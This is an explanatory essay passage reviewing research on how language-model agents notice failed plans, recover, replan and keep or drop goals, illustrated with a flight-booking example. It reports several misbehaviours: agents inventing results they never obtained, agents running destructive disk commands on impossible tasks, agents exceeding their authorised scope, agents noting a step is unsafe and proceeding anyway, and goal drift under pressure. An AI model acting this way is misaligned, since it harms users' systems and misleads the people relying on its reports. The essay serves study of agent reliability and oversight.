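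A *correct* earlier answer can also narrow what a model does next. In 50 attempts at each of three coding problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 normally wrote 13, 3 and 27 different programs. When the context already showed it giving one working solution five times, it wrote the same program in all 50 attempts. This may not matter to someone who wants working code, but an agent whose plan has failed needs a different way to reach its goal, and by then its context contains many repetitions of the failed plan.

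Nam and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers didn't solve the problem. Planting wrong answers in the training conversations worked much better, raising accuracy by 43% over ordinary reinforcement learning when the planted mistakes were the model's own. Yet this training didn't reliably help models improve over their own successive attempts. A model that disregards a bad answer can do as well as it would have at the start, but that isn't enough if it couldn't solve the problem then.

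In those experiments, the models received no new information between answers. Laban and colleagues (2025), whose work Nam and colleagues recount, studied conversations in which they did. The user revealed a task one piece at a time, and models often committed to an answer before they had all the pieces. Even after the last piece gave them everything they needed, their earlier wrong answers lowered their accuracy. This is more like the situation of an agent whose plan meets a disturbance, because new information should change the answer but the old answer interferes.

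An agent may also explain the new fact away. *Let It Go* uses the term "narrative lock-in" for cases where an agent mistakes a fluent, self-consistent explanation for an established fact and then interprets later evidence in light of it. Suppose the woman's card has expired, but her agent decides that the booking site is down for maintenance. It may then take each refusal as a further sign of maintenance and never notice the mismatch. According to *Let It Go*, corrections from users and checks by a second model often fail because they start from the same false premise. The paper proposes an outside overseer that keeps its own record of what happened and checks the agent's claims against it. The experiments cover eight kinds of task and four models, but the paper calls the results preliminary, so they are better evidence that lock-in happens than of how often it does.

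### Streaks that may not be habits

Behaviour can persist across a conversation without the conversation having caused it. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) measured how often false answers, refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) carried over from one turn to the next. In one set of requests designed to provoke refusals, models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after a turn without one. In a trivia quiz, they answered wrongly 44% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

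Simhi and colleagues measured persistence by adding two probabilities: that a behaviour present in one turn appears again in the next, and that a behaviour absent in one turn stays absent in the next. If the previous turn makes no difference, the sum is 1. It averaged 1.31 over six sets of questions. Refusal was the most persistent behaviour and giving false answers the least. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed broadly similar patterns.

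Simhi and colleagues, however, arranged the questions so that each was similar to the one before, to imitate a coherent conversation. Two dangerous requests in a row will both tend to produce refusals, and two obscure questions on the same subject will both tend to produce mistakes, even if the model has no access to earlier turns. When they shuffled the questions, the model's behavior persisted less from one question to the next. They took this to mean that history has less influence when the topic keeps changing, but shuffling would also weaken the persistence if similar questions had been producing much of it. Sinha and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by asking the same final question after different histories.

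### Whose mistake it is

Language models sometimes fail to correct errors that they are able to correct. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) places the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. If the user asks what 1 + 1 is and says the answer is 3, a model typically points out the mistake, but if it has to continue a reply that already begins "The answer is 3", it may stop there without correcting it.

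Tsui compared how often models recover from errors in their own reply with how often they recover from the same errors in the user's message. Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot, and measured it as one minus the ratio of the first rate to the second. It averaged 64.5% over 14 open models without special training in reasoning. At that average, a model that recovers from 80% of the errors in the user's message would recover from only about 28% of the same errors in its own reply. Claude Sonnet 4's blind spot was 41.4%.

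Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. Tsui traces the problem to companies' later training on example conversations in which the assistant is usually right the first time. In several popular collections, the typical example contains no word like "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. Of two large collections of reasoning written by models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training on only 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%.

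Similarly, Kumaran and colleagues found that models held on to a displayed answer less firmly when told it came from another model. In each case, only the apparent source of the content differs.

However, Tsui's two conditions also differ in that the model has to interrupt itself to correct its own error but can answer the user's error in a new message. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate this effect from the effect of who made the error. The results of Nam and colleagues suggest that the difference matters. In their tests the model always began a new message, and in maths and programming the user's errors did at least as much harm as its own. An agent usually begins a new message too, since it writes its next step after a tool has replied.

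Most of the errors in these experiments were also planted. Tsui separately collected real errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them, and may not have known the right answer to many of the rest. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having a model check its work in a fresh session, where the work looks like somebody else's. On Tsui's figures, changing the apparent author alone would lead models to catch at most about one in ten real mistakes.

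### Agents with almost nothing to read but themselves

An agent whose context is almost all its own writing shows how much earlier output can determine what an agent does next. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave six models a memory and a way to message a human operator, and told them they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and the text that ended one cycle became the input to the next.

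In seven runs, the agent set itself a project and worked on it. In four, it ran experiments on its own behaviour, and in another seven it wrote philosophy about its own nature. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 were projects and all three of Claude Opus 4.1 were philosophy, while Grok 4 did something different each time. Every run had the same instructions, so the kind of activity depended mainly on the model.

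A model's errors don't always compound as it builds on its own output. Over ten cycles, one o3 agent began with how ants find food, devised a variant of an algorithm based on their trails, wrote a program to test it, and then found four apparent faults in the program by working through it in text. So a model's own output can keep it on one project and also give it something to correct. But the agent couldn't run the program, so nothing outside the text could show whether the faults were real or the corrections worked.

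One of the Gemini 2.5 Pro agents made a falsifiable prediction that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator. Instead, it first read its notes. It recorded the failure and changed the experiment to predict only the general type of action. It also described the failure as consistent with its nature, which shows how easily an agent can fit an unwelcome result into its existing account of itself.

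These agents weren't completely cut off, since the operator answered their questions, and the answers sometimes changed what they did next. An Opus agent that had been linking its own situation to Gödel's theorems turned to more empirical subjects after the operator questioned the connection.

After the tenth cycle, Szeider also gave each agent's history to all six models and asked each model to rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (fully human). The ratings are poor evidence about experience, but they show how much an inherited history can change a model's answer. Grok 4 rated itself 1.0 on average when continuing its own histories and 9.3 when continuing Claude Sonnet 4's. The same Sonnet histories raised GPT-5's rating only from 1.0 to 3.7.

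## Noticing that a plan has failed and changing it

Szeider's agents could look for faults in their own programs, but they couldn't run the programs to find out whether they were right. The woman's agent is better placed, because the airline's system answers every request. Suppose the agent tries to book the Friday morning flight and gets a refusal. A full recovery takes five steps:

1. The agent notices that the reply means failure.
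2. It finds the cause. The flight may be full, the card may have expired, or the site may be down for a minute.
3. It chooses a response, which may be to retry, repair the plan, plan afresh, or stop and report.
4. It carries out that response, which may take many further requests.
5. It checks that a ticket now exists and gets the woman to New York in time.

If recovery takes five steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones went right, it recovers in $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of cases. An experimenter therefore can't tell from a low recovery rate which step is weak. One way to find out is to do a single step for the agent, such as telling it the cause, and measure how much the rate rises. An agent can also recover by luck after skipping a step. For example, one that resends every failed request will get past a brief outage without detecting it.

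### Faults that announce themselves and faults that don't

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark designed to separate some of these steps. Its 400 tasks each need between 5 and 15 tool calls, and its 270 simulated tools do things like book flights and send email. In each faulty run, a program makes a chosen tool fail. Where several tools could do the same job, the first one the agent calls fails, so the agent can't avoid the fault by luck.

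An announced fault returns an error message, such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable". A silent fault returns a correctly formatted reply whose content makes no sense, such as a negative number of items in stock. Either kind may be permanent or may clear when the agent calls the tool again.

The table gives the percentage of faults that agents recovered from, averaged over nine models that were warned in their instructions that tools might fail. The silent row was calculated from the gaps Zhu and colleagues report.

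| | Clears on a second call | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 81 | 38 |
| Silent | 28 | 18 |

For the faults in the left-hand column, the agent only has to call the tool again, whether the fault is silent or announced. If agents handled the silent faults they noticed as well as they handled announced ones, they noticed only about a third of the silent faults (28/81). On the same assumption, they noticed a little under half of those in the right-hand column. These rough estimates suggest that noticing is the weakest step when there is no error message.

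The warning in the instructions made a large difference to some models. The next table shows how often two of them completed the whole task with standard instructions and with the warning.

| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard instructions only) | 77.0% | 71.3% |
| Announced, clears | 49.0% → 75.5% | 59.8% → 65.3% |
| Announced, permanent | 27.0% → 39.5% | 30.0% → 42.5% |
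| Silent, clears | 5.8% → 27.8% | 6.8% → 43.3% |
| Silent, permanent | 6.0% → 25.3% | 9.0% → 34.0% |

GPT-5.5's average across the four kinds of fault rose from 31.2% to 43.6%, compared with 70.0% when nothing failed. MiniMax M2.7 hardly improved on silent faults.

With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did almost as well after a temporary, announced fault as with no fault. The warning was a few sentences of general advice, which can't have taught the model how to retry, so it must already have been able to. Similarly, Tsui found that adding the single word "Wait" led models to correct errors they had let stand.

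The standard instructions may also have made silent faults harder to handle. They told the agent to take every fact from a tool call and to "never substitute a tool result with internal knowledge". An agent that follows this strictly has little room to doubt a stock count of minus four. The second set of instructions kept the rule but also told the agent to consider whether the data made sense. So some of what Zhu and colleagues call over-trust in tools could be obedience to the standard instructions.

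Still, these results weaken the surprisal-based reply to the closed-world argument. The surprisal of a negative stock count should be high, though Zhu and colleagues didn't measure it. If it was high, it seldom led to a second call. The silent faults in ToolMaze were also the kind that are easier to detect, since they included impossible values, contradictions and missing fields. If the airline's system had listed a seven o'clock flight as leaving at nine, nothing in the output would have looked wrong.

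### From the symptom to the cause

After noticing the refusal, the agent still has to work out what to do about it. If the flight is full, it needs another flight; if the card has expired, it needs another card; and if there is a brief outage, it needs to wait a short time. None of these remedies helps with the other two problems.

To test how much diagnosis matters, *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) gave agents a brief explanation of what was wrong in a sample of 200 tasks with unreliable tools. This turned most of the failures into successes, so the agents had been capable of most of the tasks they failed but hadn't identified the problem. Some failures remained, so knowing the cause wasn't always enough.

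A tool's reply can also include an explanation. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), which reviews several such experiments, one group added a note to faulty results, naming what was wrong and listing tools that could help. Success on ToolMaze rose from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. Because the note also listed remedies, we can't credit the whole gain to better diagnosis.

Agents sometimes fail even when they are told what went wrong. Many of ToolMaze's permanent errors come with explicit messages, such as "Tool Permanently Removed" or "Feature Discontinued", yet agents recovered from only 38% of the announced permanent faults. Much of the difficulty in these cases must come at the third and fourth steps, when the agent has to find another route or accept that none exists.

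Agents did best on tasks where one step had a direct substitute, and less well on tasks with no alternatives, where the right response to a permanent fault is to stop and report it. They also did worse as the number of possible routes grew, although the most complex tasks were also longer (11 calls on average, compared with fewer than 6 in the simplest) and could contain more than one fault. Some agents kept trying. *Same Error, Different Recovery* describes another benchmark, on which agents called the same tool three or more times in a row in up to 22.2% of trials, though some of those calls may have been sensible.

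*Bench2Robust* (2026) made the choice easier by giving agents a map of which tools can replace which, rules for recovery, and statistics on how often recovery had worked in earlier runs. The agents' results improved a lot without any training. The woman's agent could use similar help, such as a note that a second try almost never works after this airline refuses a request.

Making models larger may not be enough to solve the problem. Among six open-weight (publicly downloadable) models, Zhu and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in completing tasks without faults, but only 4.9 points in recovering from faults. They conclude that recovery is a separate ability that needs its own training. However, six models are weak evidence for a trend, especially since they come from several companies and differ in much more than size.

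### Repairing an itinerary or making a new one

An agent that knows exactly what has gone wrong still has to decide how much of the old plan to keep. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of revising a trip after flights, hotels or attractions became unavailable. Every method received the original request, the accepted itinerary and a list of what was unavailable, so the test covers only the steps of recovery after the problem has been identified.

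The first method, full replanning, uses a language model only to turn the traveller's request into a list of requirements. A solver, a program that searches for a combination satisfying a set of constraints, then builds a complete new itinerary without using the old one. The second method, hierarchical repair, uses no language model. It divides the trip into tasks and subtasks and replaces the subtask that failed. If the result doesn't fit with the rest of the trip, it also replaces the larger task that contains the subtask. In the third method, local editing, a language model adds, replaces or deletes items in the existing itinerary. It gets two rounds to fix one disruption and one extra round for each further disruption.

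There were 500 cases with one disruption and 200 with two or three at once. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for one disruption and then for several.

| Method | Success (%) | Items changed | Old plan kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0 / 93.0 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 65 / 57 |
| Hierarchical repair, no language model | 96.8 / 89.0 | 1.0 / 2.2 | 93 / 87 |
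| Local editing, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.8 / 67.0 | 1.0 / 2.1 | 93 / 86 |
| Local editing, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.6 / 75.5 | 1.0 / 2.2 | 92 / 87 |
| Local editing, Qwen 3.8 Flash | 67.0 / 67.0 | 1.0 / 2.2 | 92 / 86 |

With one disruption, full replanning and hierarchical repair did about equally well, succeeding in 485 and 484 of 500 cases. With several disruptions, full replanning succeeded most often but changed about four times as many items. Full replanning might well replace a hotel that was still available on the woman's trip, because nothing in the solver's task rewarded it for leaving items unchanged. Hierarchical repair was usually fast, but it ran out of time in 12 of the 200 harder cases.

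Of the three methods, only local editing has a language model revise the plan, and it came last in most comparisons. With Gemini, it fixed 46 of 50 trips that had lost a flight and a hotel, about as many as the other methods. When trips had also lost an attraction, it fixed only 19 of 50, while full replanning fixed 46 and hierarchical repair 41. This fits the worry that a model can fix one problem but loses track when several fixes have to work together. But the groups contained different trips, and the editing method had few rounds to correct itself. Yuan and colleagues warn that such differences prevent a clean comparison of the strategies themselves.

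In 125 of the single-disruption cases, the traveller required a hotel that had become unavailable, so no valid trip existed and the right answer was to say so. Local editing gave that answer in all 125 cases with Gemini or DeepSeek, but in only 48% of them with Qwen. No method could relax the traveller's requirements, so the experiment tests whether models can revise a plan and recognise that a goal cannot be achieved, but not whether they can choose another goal.

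An agent doesn't have to do the whole search itself. The woman's agent could pass her requirements to a solver and remain responsible for noticing the cancellation. Whether to repair a plan or make a new one also depends on who else relies on the old plan. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) formalizes this trade-off.

### A better plan that looks worse

The travellers' requirements were explicit, so a program could check each new itinerary. For tasks on real websites, researchers have sometimes judged a plan by how closely it matches a person's plan. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) measured both this match and the outcome, and found that after replanning one improved and the other got worse.

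The experiment used 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the user's home store. The agent, a language model, first wrote a plan of subgoals, then tried to reach each one by clicking, typing and searching. After each attempt, a checker (another call to a language model) judged whether the agent had succeeded. If the agent kept failing, it got one chance to replan. It could continue from the last subgoal it had reached or discard the plan and write another.

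With GPT-5 nano, one round of replanning substantially raised the share of subgoals reached and the share of tasks completed, but it also made the model's plans less similar to human plans. When the model planned in English, the share of human steps with an exact counterpart in its plan fell from 60.6% to 56.1%, and the share of its own steps that matched any human step fell from 70.6% to 65.0%. When it used PDDL, a formal notation that states what each step requires and changes, exact matches fell from 67.7% to 59.0%, and the share of human steps missing from the plan rose from 2.2% to 14.5%.

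Both results can hold because they measure different things. The human plan describes the task in general terms, while the second plan comes from an agent that has seen which links are dead and which menus don't exist. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that planning after exploring produces plans the agent can carry out. Similarly, a person's plan for the woman's trip would probably be to book a flight and then a hotel. After the cancellation, a plan that begins with a bus to Seattle matches that plan less closely but is more likely to get her to her destination.

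Some of the mismatch may come from the scoring. If the agent continues from the last subgoal it reached, its new plan can leave out the steps it has already done, and a comparison with the complete human plan could count those steps as missing. The rise in success could also come from the extra attempts an agent gets when it replans, rather than from the new plan itself. To test this, an experimenter could give a second agent the same number of extra actions but keep its old plan.

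Even with human-written plans, GPT-5 nano completed only 36.4% of the tasks. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page, and in 10.4% of its failures it repeated the same action more than three times. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained very little from replanning. All the models in this study were small, but an agent that can't carry out its first plan will often have the same trouble with a revised one.

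### Ability and effort

An agent that stops after a setback may have been unable to continue, or it may have been able to and not done so. Success rates don't distinguish these cases. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate them by asking how much of its ability a model uses. Let $R$ be the score on a task. They compare the model's average score with that of an agent acting at random ($\pi_0$) and that of an agent with the same abilities that uses them fully ($\pi_c^*$):

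$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if it did badly, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

One of their tasks was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool whose readings were noisy. To find out how well a model could measure, Everitt and colleagues first asked it only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated an agent that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks it thought tallest. Suppose that random choice gives a tower of 15 cm on average, the simulated agent gets 17 cm and the model gets 16.5 cm. Then $\mathrm{GD} = 1.5/2 = 0.75$. (These figures are invented.)

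Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure several times, but went ahead without doing so. The Gemini models generally did better when the experimenters led them through the same subtasks one by one in a single conversation, so a longer context wasn't the main reason they took fewer measurements in the larger task.

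The measure depends on a model making close to a full effort on the small tasks. It also depends on the model understanding how the pieces fit together, since otherwise poor planning would look like a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues checked the logs and found that models nearly always had the right approach, though in some tasks they needed a nudge to look beyond their first idea.

A second test is closer to the flight example. The agent had to stack 15 blocks, but the tower collapsed at a preset height. The agent was then told that strong winds had caused the collapse and that it could stop or start over. In one run, GPT-4 stopped after its tower fell at five blocks, on the grounds that building might not be feasible in such weather. In another, Gemini 1.5 Pro started again after its tower fell at 11 blocks, and stacked all 15. Apart from the Gemini models, the models that persisted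 tended to be those that scored well on the other tasks.

Everitt and colleagues treat rebuilding as a sign of goal-directedness, and it does show that an agent returns to its goal after a setback. But the agent rebuilds the tower the same way as before. In James's terms, the end is fixed but the means don't vary, so a program that always restarted would also pass the test. Stopping isn't clearly a mistake either. Neither agent could know whether a second tower would stand, and according to the message, the wind was making construction very difficult.

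These models date from early 2025 at the latest. Newer models also leave some of their ability unused. In ToolMaze, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often failed to recover from a temporary error until its instructions mentioned errors. Lack of effort doesn't fully explain this, because the warning also gave the model information. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", which gave it no information, improved its towers but left them well short of what its measuring ability allowed.

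Everitt and colleagues also tried models trained to reason at length. These models often made up the environment's responses, which left them with no real failure to notice and made systematic testing difficult.

### Checking, and changes that nobody reports

The last step in recovering from a failure is to check that the recovery worked. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested agents on 30 tasks with a real file system, a database and a local web server, and introduced nine types of fault. After a fault, some agents looped or drifted from the goal. The worst outcome was an agent reporting a specific result it had never obtained. If an agent did this while booking a ticket, the user would receive a confirmation for a ticket that had not been booked.

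A second model reduced such inventions by checking the agent's claims against the tools' output and sending back corrections. The study also used two language models as judges. Their agreement score, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.58 when they sorted the agents' behaviour into types and 0.91 when they only had to compare the agent's answer with the truth. In research of this kind, counts of completed tasks are therefore more reliable than counts of how often agents "loop" or "drift".

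Checking a step after taking it is too late if the step can't be undone. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PreFlect*, give the example of an agent that deletes an important file. Their agent compares each plan with a list of common planning mistakes before acting, and writes a new plan if progress stalls. On GAIA, it solved 58.2% of the problems with GPT-4.1 and 59.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, more than the other methods they tested. These totals don't show how much reviewing plans in advance and replanning each contribute.

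In most of these experiments the disturbance comes only once, as when Yuan and colleagues presented all the disruptions to a trip together. In one of Everitt and colleagues' tasks, however, the interference continued while the agent worked. Each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and a 20% chance of returning an irrelevant Wikipedia passage along with the usual reply. No model completed the task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as their separate abilities predicted. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given tower when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it. Zhu and colleagues mention a newer benchmark, STT-Arena, that tests replanning when conditions change across time and place.

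Even in ToolMaze, every interference showed up in the next reply, and the silent faults at least put a strange value into the context. But an airline can also cancel a flight after the agent has booked it, and then nothing appears in the context until the airline sends a message or the agent checks again. An agent that checks every twelve hours will learn of the cancellation six hours late on average. In a loop like Codex's, the program stops once the model has told the woman that her flight is booked. If the airline cancels the flight on Thursday night, the model will not find out unless someone has arranged for the loop to start again.

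## When to keep, drop or replace a goal

The woman's agent could check her booking every minute and rethink the whole trip each time. It would then be sure to catch a cancellation on Thursday night, but nearly all of that work would be unnecessary because the trip is nearly always fine. If it never checked again, it would miss the cancellation. Philosophers and computer scientists were looking for a sensible policy between these extremes long before language models existed.

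### What commitment allows

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that an intention differs from a strong wish because it settles what a person will do and organises what she does next. Once a woman intends to be in New York on Saturday, she has to work out how to get there. She turns down dinner in Vancouver on Friday night because it conflicts with the trip. She also checks whether her attempts are working, and tries again if they aren't. If she reconsidered every hour whether to go, her intention couldn't guide her in any of these ways, and nobody else could rely on it.

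In 1990, Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, turned these ideas into a specification for artificial agents by stating when an agent may drop a goal. Roughly, an agent is committed to a goal $\varphi$ if it has chosen that $\varphi$ should come true, believes that it isn't true yet, and keeps to this choice until it comes to believe one of three things:

$$\text{drop } \varphi \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Bel}(\varphi)\;\lor\;\mathrm{Bel}(\varphi \text{ will never be true})\;\lor\;\mathrm{Bel}(\neg q)$$

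Here $q$ is the reason for having the goal. The agent may stop working on the trip if it believes that the woman has arrived, that she can't get there, or that the meeting is off. A cancelled flight doesn't by itself justify any of these beliefs, so a committed agent has to find another plan.

The conditions depend on what the agent believes. Cohen and Levesque's rule lets an agent give up if it wrongly concludes that the trip is impossible, and an agent that never draws this conclusion will go on forever. The rule also leaves out cost. A private jet would get the woman to New York, so the trip isn't impossible, but she would rather stay at home than pay for one. One could write "the trip is worth its cost" into $q$, but something else would then have to determine whether that is true.

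The conditions also don't settle how often an agent should check them. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, studied this with simulated agents on a grid where targets appear and disappear. A bold agent carries out its whole plan before it reconsiders, while a cautious agent reconsiders at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time deliberating, but cautious agents did better when it changed quickly, because bold ones kept heading for targets that had disappeared.

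The right amount of reconsideration depends on how fast things change and how much time and effort thinking takes. Ideally, an agent would reconsider exactly when doing so would change its mind. It can't know that in advance, but it can use evidence that correlates with a change of mind, such as a storm warning or a message from the airline.

### Putting a price on changing course

Tewari's threshold model includes the cost that Cohen and Levesque's conditions leave out. The model appears in a preprint dated November 2026. Tewari works at an investment firm that specialises in AI and may hold investments that the subject affects. He tested the mathematics numerically but ran no experiments with real agents.

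Suppose a disturbance has damaged a share $d$ of a plan with $n$ steps. The agent can repair the plan, make a new one or abandon the goal, and these are worth

$$U_{\text{repair}} = V - \Delta(d) - c_R(d) - \sigma n\,\delta_R(d)$$

$$U_{\text{replan}} = V - c_P - \sigma n\,\delta_P$$

$$U_{\text{abandon}} = W$$

$V$ is the value of carrying out the best plan still available. Repairing the old plan takes effort $c_R$, and $\Delta$ is how much worse the patched plan is than that best plan. Making a new plan takes effort $c_P$. The last term in the first two lines is a penalty of $\sigma$ for each unit by which the new plan differs from the old, where $\delta$ is the difference per step. This penalty makes sense if other people have arranged things around the old plan. $W$ is the value of the outside option, whatever the agent would do instead.

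Repairing a plan becomes less valuable as the damage to it grows, while the value of a new plan stays the same. So there is usually a single level of damage below which the agent should repair and above which it should replan. If a new plan is worth less than abandoning the goal, the agent should never replan. It should repair the plan when the damage is light and abandon the goal when the damage is heavy.

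Suppose, for illustration, that the trip is worth 10. Repairing the plan reduces that value by 10 times the damaged share $d$, counting both effort and lost quality. Making a new plan reduces it by 3, with no further penalty for switching plans. Repair is then worth $10 - 10d$ and a new plan is worth 7, so repair is better when $d$ is below 0.3. If the woman could also join the meeting by video, and this is worth 8 to her, the video call is better than a new plan, and repair is better than the call only when $d$ is below 0.2.

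| Damaged share | Repair | New plan | Best without the video option | Best with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9 | 7 | Repair | Repair |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 7 | Repair | Abandon the trip |
| 0.50 | 5 | 7 | Replan | Abandon the trip |

In the middle row, the news about the trip is the same in both cases. Whether the agent should keep the goal depends on what else the woman could do.

Penalizing changes to the plan makes repair more attractive. Suppose the trip has ten steps, a new plan changes eight of them, a repair changes $8d$, and each change subtracts 0.25 from the plan's value. A new plan is now worth 5 and a repair $10 - 12d$, which raises the threshold (again without the video option) from 0.3 to about 0.42. Tewari points out that language models are making new plans very easy to produce. If planning takes no effort and changes carry no penalty, the best policy is to replan after every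 disturbance, and the agent has a reason to keep the old plan only if people depend on it.

The damaged share includes every step that depends on a broken one. If a trip has five bookings and each depends on the one before, a random failure puts three in doubt on average, including the one that failed. If the bookings are independent, it affects only one. Counting every dependent step gives an upper limit, because a replacement flight that lands at the same hour leaves the taxi and the hotel as they were.

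The model also gives a rule for when an agent should stop to measure the damage. In the example without the video option or the penalty for change, suppose the damaged share is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. If the agent doesn't check, repair and replanning are each worth 7 on average. If it checks, it can repair in the first case and replan in the second, which is worth 8 on average, so checking is worthwhile if it reduces that value by less than 1. If the agent already knew the share was above 0.3, checking would add nothing, because the agent would replan whatever it found.

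Tewari finds that an agent facing repeated disturbances should sometimes keep a plan it would no longer choose, because changing it would be worse than putting up with it. In 22 of 25 simulated settings, more frequent disturbances made it worthwhile to tolerate more mismatch, since the next disturbance would soon damage a repaired plan too. This seems to conflict with Kinny and Georgeff's result that a fast-changing world favours caution, but they varied how often an agent reconsiders its plan, while Tewari describes how bad things must get before it is worth acting. An agent in a fast-changing world might therefore do well to check its plan often but rarely change it.

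An agent can count broken bookings, but it can't work out from the airline's replies that a video call is worth 8 to the woman. She has to tell it, or it has to ask her. Asking a person is one of the outside options in the model, and it will often be the best one for an agent that works for somebody else.

### Going on when there is reason to stop

An impossible task shows most clearly whether an agent can drop a goal, because no plan can succeed. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) included such tasks in *Just Do It!?*, a study of agents that operate a desktop computer. They use "blind goal-directedness" to mean pursuing the user's request regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. In 30 of their benchmark's 90 tasks, harm becomes apparent only from the context, as when a file that the agent has to post turns out to contain a threat. Another 30 leave out something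 important, and the last 30 are contradictory or impossible.

One impossible task was to create a 20,000-gigabyte swap partition (disk space that a computer uses as extra memory) on a 54-gigabyte disk. After failing in the graphical program, some agents tried several powerful disk commands on the command line. Sometimes this damaged the partition table so badly that the virtual machine would no longer start. By James's criterion of a fixed end and varying means, these agents did well, like the frog under the sealed lid, but unlike the frog they damaged their surroundings. Persistence can also lead an agent to exceed the limits of its task. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their agents had gone beyond their authorised scope.

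For each run, a language model judged whether the agent showed an intention to pursue the goal blindly and whether it fully carried out that intention. The table gives both as percentages of tasks.

| Model | Contradictory or impossible: intended / carried out | All tasks: intended / carried out |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.6 / 33.3 | 95.5 / 57.7 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 93.3 / 10.0 | 88.8 / 17.7 |
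| o4-mini | 93.3 / 40.0 | 86.6 / 57.7 |
| GPT-5 | 96.6 / 36.6 | 85.5 / 45.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.0 / 33.3 | 84.4 / 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.3 / 16.6 | 84.4 / 21.1 |
| Computer-Use-Preview | 83.3 / 23.3 | 73.3 / 43.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.0 / 33.3 | 65.5 / 35.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 70.0 / 33.3 | 63.3 / 38.9 |
| Average | 87.4 / 28.9 | 80.8 / 41.3 |

The two small models, Llama and Qwen, did the least damage overall, but only because they were bad at doing what they set out to do. Agents rarely finished tasks in the contradictory or impossible group, partly because nearly half of those tasks can't be finished.

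These rates don't measure how often agents behave like this in ordinary use, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks in trial runs until they reliably brought the behaviour out. The judge agreed with people's labels 93.75% of the time, but the sample was only 48 runs, all by GPT-4.1. In some of the contradictory tasks, it is also unclear which part of the request is the goal. In one, the agent is supposed to protect confidential files by giving every user full access to them. An agent that grants the access has followed the instructions about the method but left the files unprotected.

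Extra instructions helped some models a lot. One prompt told agents not to pursue the goal blindly and to consider safety, feasibility and context. A second prompt also told them to pause before each step and reflect on what they had done. With the second prompt, Claude Opus 4's rate of blind intentions across all tasks fell from 63.3% to 21.1%, and GPT-4.1's fell from 84.4% to 44.4%. Most other models improved less, and Qwen got slightly worse. The warning about faulty tools in ToolMaze had a similarly uneven effect.

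But some agents wrote down a good reason to stop and then carried on. Under the reflective prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 noted that the 20,000-gigabyte partition was unsafe and unrealistic, then wrote that it should proceed as requested. When asked to protect the files, o4-mini wrote that full access was insecure and named a safer setting, but still typed the command for full access. The agents may have been too deferential, treating the user's request as a reason that outweighed all others.

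### Changing when nothing justifies it

An agent can also drop its goal without good reason. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The standing instructions gave the agent one goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Over several simulated quarters, it then received news and emails that favoured a competing goal, such as maximising profit. None of them directly told it to change its goal.

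The fund makes drift measurable because each stock serves one goal or the other. Let $\phi_b$ be the share of the available budget that the agent puts into the right stocks without pressure, and $\phi_e$ the share under pressure. The drift score is $\phi_b - \phi_e$, or zero if this is negative. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

When the instructions only stated the goal, all four models drifted. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with profit as the assigned goal, and from 0.25 to 0.37 with emissions as the goal. Because the models drifted in both directions, a simple preference for the environment can't explain all of it. Telling the agent that this was its only goal and that it should completely ignore the other removed most of the drift.

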